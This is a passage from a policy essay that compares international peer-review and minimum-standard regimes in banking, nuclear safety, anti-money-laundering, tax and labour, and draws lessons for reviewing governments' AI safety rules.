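The Basel Committee has reviewed its members' bank rules since 2012. A review takes about a year, and the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The government compares its own rules with the Basel standard and submits the result.
2. A team of experts from other members' authorities checks the rules line by line, with two people responsible for each part.
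3. The team estimates how much each gap changes the ratios that banks report. It normally uses a sample of banks that hold at least 60 percent of the relevant assets.
4. The government receives a draft with provisional grades. It can comment on the draft, and can still change its rules until a cut-off date nearly three months before publication.
5. A separate group of experts reviews the draft, and the full Committee approves it by consensus. The country under review takes no part in that decision.
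6. The Committee publishes the report with the government's reply.

The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant and non-compliant. A country's grade depends on how much its gaps matter for financial stability and fair competition. A country can't offset a gap in one area by being stricter in another, and its overall grade should normally be no more than one step above its worst grade for any part of the standard.

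The cut-off date gives a government a reason to act before its grade is published. Suppose a draft report lists four gaps and a proposed grade of "largely compliant". If the government closes all four with binding rules by that date, the published grade will be "compliant", and an annex will list the corrections. The Committee can also postpone a report, normally by up to three months, if the delay would lead to materially better rules.

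Published grades therefore understate what the reviews achieve. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) reports that many members had already amended their rules because of the findings. The Committee was describing its own programme, though, and some of the corrections may have been easy to make.

The European Union kept the gaps in compliance that mattered most to it. Its rules fully met the standard in eight of 14 areas, but the Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, then the name of the second-lowest grade. EU rules let banks hold less capital than Basel required against some loans to governments and companies, and exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) explains that European lawmakers had changed the rules to favour this kind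 of financing. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament responded to the grade by calling the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency". More than a decade later, EU law still contains the derivatives exemption.

Bruegel argued that this would weaken the EU's voice in future negotiations. That may be true, but European lawmakers evidently thought it was worth it. Pressure also seems to fade after an assessment is published. Governments have to report back only if they change their rules, and the United States had nothing new to report for 2018, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP jurisdictional assessments*.

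The reviewers read a country's rules but don't check whether banks and supervisors follow them. They would have missed the low default estimates that Behn and colleagues found at German banks, because the rules allowed banks to use their own models.

The Committee has since made delay more embarrassing. A member that has not published final versions of the latest capital rules by 1 January 2028 will automatically receive a temporary grade of "non-compliant", though the grade carries no penalty. The United States has a little over a year to finish its rules and avoid that grade.

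### Nuclear safety reviews behind closed doors

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Unlike the Basel accords, it is a treaty, but its duties are general. For example, a government must take "appropriate steps" to ensure that nuclear plants have enough qualified staff, and must keep its regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes much more detailed safety standards, but these do not bind the treaty's members.

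Every three years, each government writes a report on how it meets these duties. Other governments read the report and send written questions, which the reporting government answers before a meeting in Vienna. There, each country presents its report to a group of other countries and takes more questions. These discussions are confidential under the treaty. The countries then agree on a public summary, which rarely criticises a country by name. The reviewers do not visit any plants, and a government that performs badly faces no sanction.

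Japan went through peer review several times before the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011. Its reports showed that its nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Other governments could see the conflict of interest but could not make Japan remove it. An IAEA team that visited at Japan's invitation in 2007 judged the regulator effectively independent and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. In 2012, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

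The reviews did not reveal the tsunami risk. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated internally that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, above the 5.7 metres it had planned for. It gave the regulator that estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The officials who wrote the report did not have the estimate, so other governments could not have found it there.

After the accident, Switzerland proposed amending the treaty to require existing plants to make upgrades that would limit long-term contamination. The United States and other countries opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

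### Why American plant operators listened to one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. About every two years, a team of around 20 people, some on loan from other operators, spends two weeks at each plant. The team watches the staff work and compares what it sees with detailed standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, but does not publish the rating.

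Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why these ratings mattered even though they were confidential. INPO presented them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to sit among colleagues who knew it was badly run. Those colleagues had money at stake, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and American law makes every operator contribute to the compensation if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Confidentiality probably made the inspections more accurate too, since staff could admit mistakes without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

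Even so, INPO sometimes needed help from the government. It had pressed Philadelphia Electric for years to improve its Peach Bottom plant, without much success. In March 1987 federal regulators shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended partly on the federal regulator, which could close a plant.

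Industry figures show that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per American reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal rules also became much stricter after Three Mile Island. INPO's inspections could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid, which both INPO and federal inspectors had overlooked.

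Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Its teams visit plants and keep their findings confidential, but not every country has a mutual insurer or a regulator as strong as the American one. When WANO reviewed Japanese plants before 2011, it concentrated on how well staff ran them, not on whether the plants could survive a flood. It broadened its reviews after Fukushima. Visits therefore help only with the dangers that reviewers check for.

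### When a bad review drives money away

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The standards are not binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them. Experts from other countries examine a government's laws and then visit for about two weeks to see whether banks, police and supervisors apply them. The published report has separate grades for the laws and their results. A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve, and if it makes too little progress, FATF may put it on a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

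FATF can't fine a country, but foreign banks and investors can make a grey-listing expensive. A bank that handles payments from a grey-listed country can expect more questions from its own supervisor. Like the insurers of American nuclear plants, the bank acts to protect itself, so it may demand more documents, charge more or stop doing business there.

Kida and Paetzold, in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, and foreign direct investment by 3 percent of GDP. Grey-listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and statistical controls may not fully account for them.

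Other studies found smaller effects or none. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the international payment messaging network, and found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect of FATF's blacklisting on international bank flows. The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but governments take the threat seriously. South Africa amended five laws in December 2022 to avoid the grey list. FATF listed it anyway two months later, mainly because enforcement was weak, and removed it in October 2025 after it completed a 22-point plan.

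Governments find it easier to pass laws than to enforce them. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that most were much less effective in practice. International standards require firms that set up companies to identify their customers. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this. Posing as consultants, they sent thousands of emails to firms in more than 180 countries asking to set up companies whose real owners would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in wealthy countries such as the United States.

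Tax havens have faced more pressure than the United States. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it never grey-listed the country. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. Like the penalties in the global minimum tax, grey-listing works best against countries that depend on foreign money and have little power to retaliate.

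### The OECD's new test for minimum tax laws

Peer review will soon help decide which national minimum tax laws are "qualified", meaning that other countries defer to them. So far, governments have certified their own laws, and EY (2025) counted 42 income inclusion rules and 43 domestic top-up taxes provisionally approved on this basis.

Under the provisional system, a government sends the OECD a summary of its law, which the OECD shares with all members of the wider group, any of whom can ask questions. The OECD's *Qualified Status under the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) explains that if the answers do not satisfy everyone, the members can refuse approval as long as no more than one of them disagrees. A country therefore needs one other member's support, besides its own vote, to save its law. If the members fail to agree, the government's own assessment of its law stands, although the government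 can expect an earlier full review.

The framework of 11 September 2026 replaces self-certification with a full legislative review. Other members will compare each law with the model rules and their official guidance, and will separately monitor how each government applies it. The OECD originally expected these reviews to start within two years of a law taking effect. Countries whose laws took effect by 1 April 2025 now generally have three years, Mondaq reports, so the first reviews should begin soon.

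If a low-tax country's top-up tax failed the review and lost its qualified status, companies there could be taxed twice on the same profit. However, the loss of status would not apply to earlier years, so a government could benefit from a defective law until the review ended. It is also too early to know whether members would fail a law passed by a powerful country.

### What the AI safety institutes can do

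The reviews differ in what the reviewers can see and in what happens after a bad result.

| Review | Standard | What reviewers examine | Who learns the result | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Detailed | Written rules | Everyone | Embarrassment, perhaps less influence |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | General | The government's own report | Mostly other governments | None |
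| INPO | Detailed | A working plant | Company heads and the insurer | Higher premiums, pressure from other operators |
| FATF | Detailed | Laws and practice | Everyone | Foreign banks and investors may withdraw |
| OECD tax review | Detailed | Laws, with separate monitoring of practice | Everyone | Other countries can tax the same profit |

Peer review works best when the standard is detailed enough for reviewers to identify a breach, they can see what happens in practice, and someone who learns the result has a reason to act on it. Most reviews of governments must be published to meet the last condition, because foreign banks, voters and investors can't respond to a grade they haven't seen. INPO could keep its ratings private because it gave them to the people who could apply pressure.

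Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies with technical staff who study and test advanced AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan but not China, launched an international network of them in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have jointly tested the same models and compared methods. This is useful preparation for a review system, because inspectors need to measure a model the same way to grade it fairly.

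But the institutes have no agreed standard to test against. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that they had done fairly little to set standards, although it considered them well placed to do so. Most also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The EU's AI Office is an exception, because the AI Act lets it demand access and impose fines. A separate technical problem is that tests of a finished model can't establish everything a developer did during training.

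The network tests models rather than reviewing governments. If a member stopped enforcing its own safety rules, no other member would be responsible for reporting it, and the network could not impose a penalty. Developers report on themselves under the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. In 2024 the OECD began work on a way to monitor the code, according to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). Such self-reporting resembles the national reports on nuclear safety, and would miss anything a developer chose to leave out.

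A review system could start with a small group of countries. The 2024 paper on the institutes suggests that a group of like-minded countries could agree quickly on safety thresholds but would lack legitimacy elsewhere. It also suggests that a group including both the United States and China would be better suited to standards such as plans for responding to incidents. Reviewers could check whether a government and its developers had such a plan, and could watch them rehearse it, without seeing inside a model.

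## Why did the WTO not adopt a labour standards clause?

In the 1990s, unions and several rich countries wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members, to adopt a clause penalising countries that violated basic rights at work. The WTO makes such decisions by consensus, and many poorer members refused because they thought rich countries would use the clause to keep out their exports.

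### A standard without a penalty

The International Labour Organization (ILO) already had labour standards. Governments founded it in 1919, partly because they feared a race to the bottom. The preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) states that "the failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to others that want to improve theirs.

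Each member sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government and one each for employers and workers. The delegates can adopt a treaty, called a convention, by a two-thirds majority. Under the ILO constitution, governments then have at most 18 months to put the convention before their legislatures. If a legislature rejects it, the government only has to report from time to time on its law and practice in that area. A government can therefore vote for a strict convention and never be bound by it. Conventions set minimum standards, since the constitution protects any national law that treats workers better.

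Countries that ratify an ILO convention report on how they apply it, and a committee of independent lawyers reviews the reports. Unions and employers' associations can object if a government breaks its commitments. Any conference delegate, or another country that has ratified the same convention, can file a formal complaint, and the ILO may then appoint a commission of inquiry. If the government ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO constitution allows the governing body to propose whatever action it considers "wise and expedient". The 1919 text mentioned economic measures, but members removed those words in 1946.

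The WTO had a stronger remedy than the ILO. If a country loses a trade dispute and doesn't change its policy, the country that complained can raise tariffs on the losing country's goods. Supporters of a labour clause wanted to use that power to enforce the ILO's most basic standards.

### From Singapore to Seattle

Before the WTO existed, the European Parliament proposed adding labour standards to the trade system in 1983 and 1994, and the US government did so in 1986, according to Perlego's *International Labor Standards*. The WTO newsletter reported that labour was the most contentious issue when trade ministers met in Singapore in December 1996.

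In their declaration (WTO, 1996), the ministers renewed their commitment to "internationally recognized core labour standards" but left the ILO to set and deal with them. They rejected the use of labour standards for protectionism and agreed that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question". Supporters of the clause hoped the declaration would be a step towards enforceable rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WTO's Small Step Forward on Workers' Rights*. But Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors international institutions, judged that developing countries had protected their interests better on labour than on any other new issue.

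The United States tried again in Seattle in 1999, proposing a WTO working group on trade and labour. Tens of thousands of people, many of them union members, protested outside the meeting. President Bill Clinton told a local newspaper that he ultimately favoured sanctions for countries that broke the labour provisions of trade agreements. Developing countries took his remark as confirmation that a working group would be the first step towards penalties.

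The talks collapsed on 3 December, and labour was only one of the reasons. Governments also disagreed about farm subsidies, and many African, Caribbean and Latin American delegates complained that larger countries had shut them out of important meetings. Ministers reaffirmed the Singapore text in Doha in 2001. *Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet, 2019) describes that text as the WTO's only official statement on labour standards.

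### Protection or basic rights

Poor countries compete partly through low wages, and their governments had reason to doubt the motives behind the clause. An American textile company losing orders to Bangladesh benefits from a tariff on Bangladeshi shirts whether or not the tariff helps anyone in Bangladesh. Rich countries still had quotas on clothing imports, which made their concern for foreign garment workers less convincing.

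Trade penalties can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. In 1992 a US senator proposed banning imports made with child labour. Bangladeshi clothing factories dismissed an estimated 50,000 children, although the bill never became law. According to UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1997*, some of them went on to worse work, such as stone breaking or prostitution.

Supporters replied that they were not asking for a global minimum wage. A paper hosted by ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, argues that basic standards would prevent the most extreme exploitation without ending developing countries' comparative advantage. Suppose a worker costs $200 a month in one country and $3,000 in another. If free unions raised the lower wage by 20 percent, the worker would cost $240, still far less than $3,000. Factories there would lose some sales only to other low-wage countries that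 kept suppressing their unions, which is why supporters wanted the standard to apply to every country.

Supporters also addressed the fear of abuse. Another proposal, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, would have let only the ILO interpret the standards, so that an importing country couldn't invent a violation. But governments would still have chosen which violations to pursue, and tariffs, like grey-listing, would have worked mainly against countries too small to retaliate. Supporters were right that basic rights need not destroy a poor country's advantage, but they had no good answer to this imbalance.

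### A short list for everyone

The ILO responded to the dispute by adopting the Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work in June 1998. The declaration selected four subjects from the ILO's many conventions: freedom to form unions and bargain collectively, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. Membership alone obliges a country to respect these principles, even if it has not ratified the conventions behind them. The duty therefore covered the United States and China, neither of which had ratified the two main conventions on union rights. No delegate voted against the declaration, though 43 abstained. Members added a safe and healthy working environment to the list in 2022.

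Delegates also repeated the Singapore assurance about protectionism. The declaration carries no penalties and relies on reports and technical help. By 2020 every ILO member had ratified a 1999 convention against the worst forms of child labour, which no earlier convention had achieved. The ILO and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were still in child labour in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000, but economic growth and wider access to school could explain much of the fall.

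### Article 33 in Myanmar and Belarus

The ILO first used Article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar. Conference delegates had filed a complaint in 1996, and a commission of inquiry found "widespread and systematic use" of forced labour, the ILO reports. The conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they were not supporting forced labour. It could not require them to act, and few governments took new measures straight away.

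Myanmar's military government let an ILO liaison officer work in the country from 2002 and in 2007 agreed to a procedure for complaints about forced labour. A civilian-led reform of local government law made forced labour a crime in 2012, and the ILO lifted its remaining restrictions the next year. Article 33 probably helped the ILO get into the country. Its role in the later reforms is less clear, because Myanmar was also trying to end much broader Western sanctions.

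The improvement did not last. After the military seized power in 2021, a new inquiry found forced labour and attacks on unions, and in June 2025 the ILO's conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar again. This was only the third use of the article in the ILO's history, according to the International Trade Union Confederation's *Myanmar* (2025). Myanmar's labour ministry called the decision politically motivated and said it would not affect any businesses, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025).

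The other case was Belarus, in June 2023. The ILO had set up an inquiry in 2003 into its treatment of unions, according to IndustriALL, a global union federation, so Belarus had ignored the findings for almost two decades. The vote was 301 to 54 with 108 abstentions, according to Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023). The European Union had already withdrawn Belarus's trade preferences in 2007 over the same violations, but the government did not change its policy. A government that sees independent unions as a threat to its survival may accept a considerable loss of trade.

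### Do countries compete labour standards down?

The ILO's founders assumed that weak standards in one country hold back others. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, tested this with data from 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's standards tended to fall when other countries' standards fell. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, and strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

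An earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), explains the method in detail. It uses an index of 37 kinds of violations of union rights in 148 countries between 1985 and 2002, and assumes that governments pay more attention to larger economies. It estimates that if every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score would fall by about 0.41 points. Countries that had ratified the ILO's two main conventions on union rights had better laws but worse enforcement, which suggests that some governments promised to protect these rights and then ignored violations.

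These estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. When the draft allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year, the relationship became strongly negative, so that a fall elsewhere appeared to cause a much larger rise at home. Davies and Vadlamannati blame this implausible result on the way the measure is constructed. Still, a result that reverses when the method changes is not strong evidence on its own.

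Mosley and Uno (2007) studied labour rights in 90 developing countries, using data from 1986 to 2002. Countries that received more foreign investment had better labour rights, but competition in trade pushed rights down. The first finding doesn't rule out a race to the bottom for investment, because governments may weaken enforcement to attract foreign companies even if those companies don't want weaker enforcement.

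Later research casts doubt on the second finding. In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) found no race to the bottom in export competition in two samples of more than 130 countries each. They looked only at cases in which competitors' practices had worsened. They gave more weight to competitors that sold similar products in large quantities, so Cambodia's closest rival might be China rather than an oil exporter of similar size. They did not test competition for investment.

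Trade may even raise labour standards. Mosley and two colleagues found that labour rights tend to improve in developing countries that export more to countries with better standards, according to an article by Mosley quoted in The American Prospect (2011). The evidence for a race to the bottom is therefore weakest for exports, which the WTO clause was meant to regulate. Supporters had a better case for the clause as a way to protect basic rights than as a way to stop a race.

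### When trade terms changed practice

Two smaller agreements show what a trade condition can do when the incentive is clear. Under one, the United States, which limited clothing imports from Cambodia, offered in 1999 to raise the limit by up to 14 percent a year if Cambodian factories substantially complied with labour law and basic standards. The ILO inspected the factories. A factory could have ignored the law and hoped that others would earn the increase, but the Cambodian government required exporters to accept inspections.

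The inspectors reported better compliance with pay rules, although excessive overtime remained common. The bonus ended when the worldwide system of clothing quotas expired at the end of 2004, but inspections continued because foreign brands wanted them. The ILO stopped naming individual factories in its public reports in 2006. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang et al., 2012) found that improvement then slowed, though factories did not return to their old practices. Brands that cared about their reputations were evidently providing part of the incentive that had come from the American bonus.

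The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, allows penalties against individual workplaces. Under its rapid response mechanism, the United States can ask Mexico to investigate a factory that denies workers their union rights. If the two governments can't agree on a remedy, a panel can examine the case, and the United States can eventually withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or block its goods.

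The first case, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where someone had destroyed ballots in a vote on a union contract. The plant made pickup trucks, which could have faced a 25 percent American tariff without the agreement. Workers rejected the old contract in a new vote that August, elected an independent union in February 2022 and won an 8.5 percent raise that May. The United States has since used the mechanism at dozens of other Mexican workplaces.

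The tariff threat was not the only cause, because Mexico had also reformed its labour law in 2019, and American money helped it carry out the reform. The mechanism is also lopsided, because Mexico can use it against an American workplace only in very narrow circumstances. Mexico accepted these terms to keep its access to the American market, but the WTO's developing countries already had access and had no reason to accept a similar condition.

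### How AI differs from clothing

Poorer countries would have less reason to see an AI safety standard as an attack on their industries, since few of them have a frontier developer to protect. The danger from an unsafe model can also cross borders, so foreign governments have a better reason to intervene than they do over factory wages. But a country that hopes to build its own models later may suspect that the countries now ahead want to make catching up more expensive. A government could also fail a foreign model on safety grounds to help its own developers. Having an independent body interpret the standard, as the labour clause's supporters proposed for that clause, would help with this protectionism but not with the suspicion about catching up.

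As in the Cambodian agreement, countries could receive something in return for enforcing the standard. Those that might host data centres could get advanced chips, access to models or help with testing. This could work for a country with spare electricity that depends on foreign chips, because it would lose more by hosting a careless developer than it would gain. Such an offer would do little to persuade the United States, which already has the chips and the models, and China would probably want far more than testing help.

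A short list of duties would make agreement on AI standards easier, as it did for the ILO in 1998, but only if the duties were concrete. The ILO could keep its list to four principles because it had spent decades interpreting the detailed conventions behind them. Governments have no comparable body of decisions to clarify a principle such as "test models adequately". Weak enforcement of union rights is another reason for reviewers to look at practice as well as law.

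The largest difference is that few countries have frontier developers. Clothing companies can choose among dozens of countries, so a labour standard needs very wide membership, and inspectors have to cover thousands of factories. An AI standard could begin with a few governments and a dozen or so developers, and inspectors could examine each developer closely, as they did the plant in Silao. But a labour agreement can continue if one clothing exporter leaves, whereas if either the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, some of the most capable developers would be outside it and the other country would have a strong reason to leave.

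## Do minimum standards become ceilings or lowest common denominators?

An AI agreement that needs both the United States and China can't be stricter than the less willing of the two will accept. It may end up as a lowest common denominator, a standard so low that the least willing participant already meets it, in which case it would change nothing. A minimum standard could also make things worse if governments treated it as all that anyone expected of them and dropped stricter rules they already had. This ceiling effect can occur even when the minimum is demanding.

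### The least willing participant

The political scientist Arild Underdal described the lowest-common-denominator problem in a 1980 study of fisheries negotiations. His "law of the least ambitious programme" holds that when every party has to agree, the result can go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Suppose five countries would accept at most 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 months of mandatory safety testing before a developer releases a model. If all five have to agree, there will be no mandatory testing. If a majority can bind the rest, they could agree on two months. The two keenest countries could agree on four months, but only for their own developers.

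Reluctant governments sometimes accept stricter standards because others offer them benefits or threaten them. The United States offered Cambodia larger clothing quotas, and access to financial markets in New York and London gave other countries a reason to accept the Basel capital ratio.

A very low standard can look successful because governments keep promises that require little change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare such treaties to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75 percent and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it chose easier music. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes countries depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argue that compliance rates mean little unless we also know the treaty's depth.

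One of their examples is SALT II, a 1979 American–Soviet arms treaty. It reduced the number of launchers but would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had planned. They also cite research which found that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts the Montreal Protocol required.

Deeper agreements need stronger penalties, according to one model of trade agreements. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a while. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent reduction. But as the reductions get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so even permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a reduction of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but world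 trade rules developed in a similar way. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also took away the losing country's power to block a ruling against it.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of the scholars whom the paper criticises, think governments rarely break treaties on purpose. In their view, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of staff or money, and economic or social changes that nobody could control. They recommend better ways to settle disputes, practical help and more openness. They point out that only major powers can impose sanctions alone and that sanctions work mostly against weak countries, so other governments doubt that sanctions are legitimate. Openness can also deter a government that intends to cheat, because it expects to gain less if others will probably find out.

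Each side may be right about different duties. A government that fails to collect reports of AI incidents may lack qualified staff, in which case help would do more good than a penalty. A government that lets its leading developer skip six months of testing, however, is probably doing so deliberately.

### Starting small

Willing countries can avoid a reluctant country's veto by starting without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that a group that begins with its most committed members, and admits others as their preferences move closer to the group's, can reach a deeper agreement than one that includes everyone from the start. Latecomers have to accept existing rules instead of bargaining them down. The Basel capital standard spread roughly this way.

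A shallow agreement can also become deeper. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by 2000. Industry had found substitutes by then, which made the later steps cheaper. By contrast, members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety refused to tighten its general duties even after Fukushima.

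An AI agreement that starts with modest duties should therefore set a date for reviewing them and a procedure for making them stricter, such as the tacit acceptance used for shipping rules. But if the members' rules become strict while China or the United States stays out, the reward for staying out grows, as it did with the European tax on interest.

### How a minimum can raise the rates above it

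Economists have studied the ceiling effect mostly in taxation, where it's easy to see whether a government has moved towards the minimum. Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, modelled two countries of different sizes whose residents can shop across the border. Each government sets its sales tax to raise as much revenue as possible. The smaller country chooses the lower rate, because it has few shoppers of its own and many foreign ones to attract. Both countries gain from a minimum anywhere between their rates, but a common rate in that range would leave the smaller country worse off.

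*Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation* (Hebous and Keen, 2022) adapted the model to companies that shift profits on paper. This example applies its equations to two governments that care only about revenue. Companies in a large country earn 100, while a tax haven has no profitable companies of its own. The share of profit that companies shift is the gap between the two tax rates divided by 37.5 percentage points, a number that reflects how expensive shifting is. The large country raises the most revenue by setting its rate at the average of 37.5 percent and the haven's rate.

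| Situation | Haven's rate | Large country's rate | Profit shifted | Haven's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| 15% minimum, large country raises its rate | 15% | 26.25% | 30 | 4.5 | 18.4 |
| 15% minimum, large country does nothing | 15% | 25% | 26.7 | 4.0 | 18.3 |
| 15% minimum, large country cuts its rate | 15% | 22.5% | 20 | 3.0 | 18.0 |

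If the large country keeps its tax rate unchanged, the haven loses a little revenue, because less profit arrives. But the large country now keeps more profit at home, so each extra point of tax raises more money, and its best response is to raise its rate to 26.25 percent. That sends some profit back to the haven, which collects 4.5 instead of 4.2. In this example the haven gains from any minimum below 25 percent. The range is narrower if the large country's government also values the tax its companies save. In one such case, Hebous and Keen find that the haven gains only from minimums up to 16.7 percent.

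These results rest on strong assumptions. The models have only two countries, which set their tax rates at the same time and have no other tools. Companies can move profits but not factories. Kanbur and Keen also assumed that goods cost the same before tax in both countries. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, drops that assumption and finds that a minimum rate can reduce a country's revenue.

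### How a minimum can lower them

Hebous and Keen point out that the result changes if the high-tax country moves first. Without a minimum, it hesitates to cut its rate because the haven would cut its own in response. Once a minimum prevents this, the high-tax country can safely reduce its rate, and the haven loses revenue. The last row of the table illustrates such a cut.

A minimum tax can also lead high-tax countries to cut their rates, because it makes attracting a factory worth more to them. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country with a 25 percent tax and shifts 30 of it to a tax haven, so the country collects 17.5. If a minimum tax reduces the shifted profit to 10, the country collects 22.5. *The global minimum tax raises more revenues than you think* (Janeba and Schjelderup, 2023) shows that two high-tax countries may then compete harder for companies. Their tax rates tend to fall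 if each company was already paying a lot of tax, and to rise if profit shifting had left little to collect. If the countries compete with cash subsidies instead, the subsidies cancel out the whole gain in revenue.

In 2004 a German federal law imposed a minimum business tax on towns, some of which had charged nothing. *Constrained Tax Competition* (von Schwerin and Buettner, 2016) found that towns already above the minimum responded by raising their rates. *Tax Competition Effects of a Minimum Tax Rate* (Buettner and Poehnlein, 2023) compared towns near the former havens with towns further away and found that most did not change their rates. Only high-tax towns responded, and Hebous and Keen report that these towns cut theirs. The law can therefore support either theory, depending on the method, but neither study suggests that rates generally fell to the minimum.

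### What governments have done since 2021

National corporate tax rates have not fallen to 15 percent either. According to the OECD's statistics, the average rate fell from 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in 2021 and then stayed there until at least 2025. Slovenia raised its rate from 19 to 22 percent in 2024, and the Czech Republic from 19 to 21. Britain went from 19 to 25 percent in 2023, but it had announced the increase before countries agreed on the minimum. By contrast, Germany plans to cut its combined rate from about 30 to 25 percent by 2032, and Portugal plans to cut its main rate to 17 percent by 2028. Budget deficits and elections influence all these decisions, so the minimum's effect is hard to isolate.

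Competition has moved into areas that the minimum tax doesn't cover. Ireland applies 15 percent to large multinationals but still charges smaller companies 12.5 percent. The model in Haufler and Kato's *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) predicts this kind of split. Singapore has introduced a refundable investment credit, Vietnam has set up a fund to subsidise high-tech investors, and in May 2025 voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt approved a fund to support companies. These policies look more like the subsidies in Janeba and Schjelderup's model than like a cut in rates towards 15 percent.

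Bank regulation has examples of governments exceeding an international minimum and of governments falling back toward it. The Basel accord expressly lets governments set higher requirements, and after the financial crisis several did. The United States required its largest banking groups to hold capital worth at least 5 percent of their total exposures, when the basic Basel minimum was 3 percent. In November 2025 American regulators replaced the 5 percent with a lower requirement that follows Basel's formula for such banks. They argued that the stricter rule had discouraged banks from trading government bonds. In Switzerland, after Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the government proposed a stricter rule that would make UBS, the country's one remaining giant bank, fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital. UBS objected that foreign rivals would not have to do the same.

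The United States could have made its cut without an international minimum. But the Basel formula gave regulators a defensible level to cut to, which is one way a minimum can act as a ceiling. The Swiss proposal suggests that a government will still set requirements above the minimum if a failure would be expensive enough for its own country.

### Whether the text allows stricter rules

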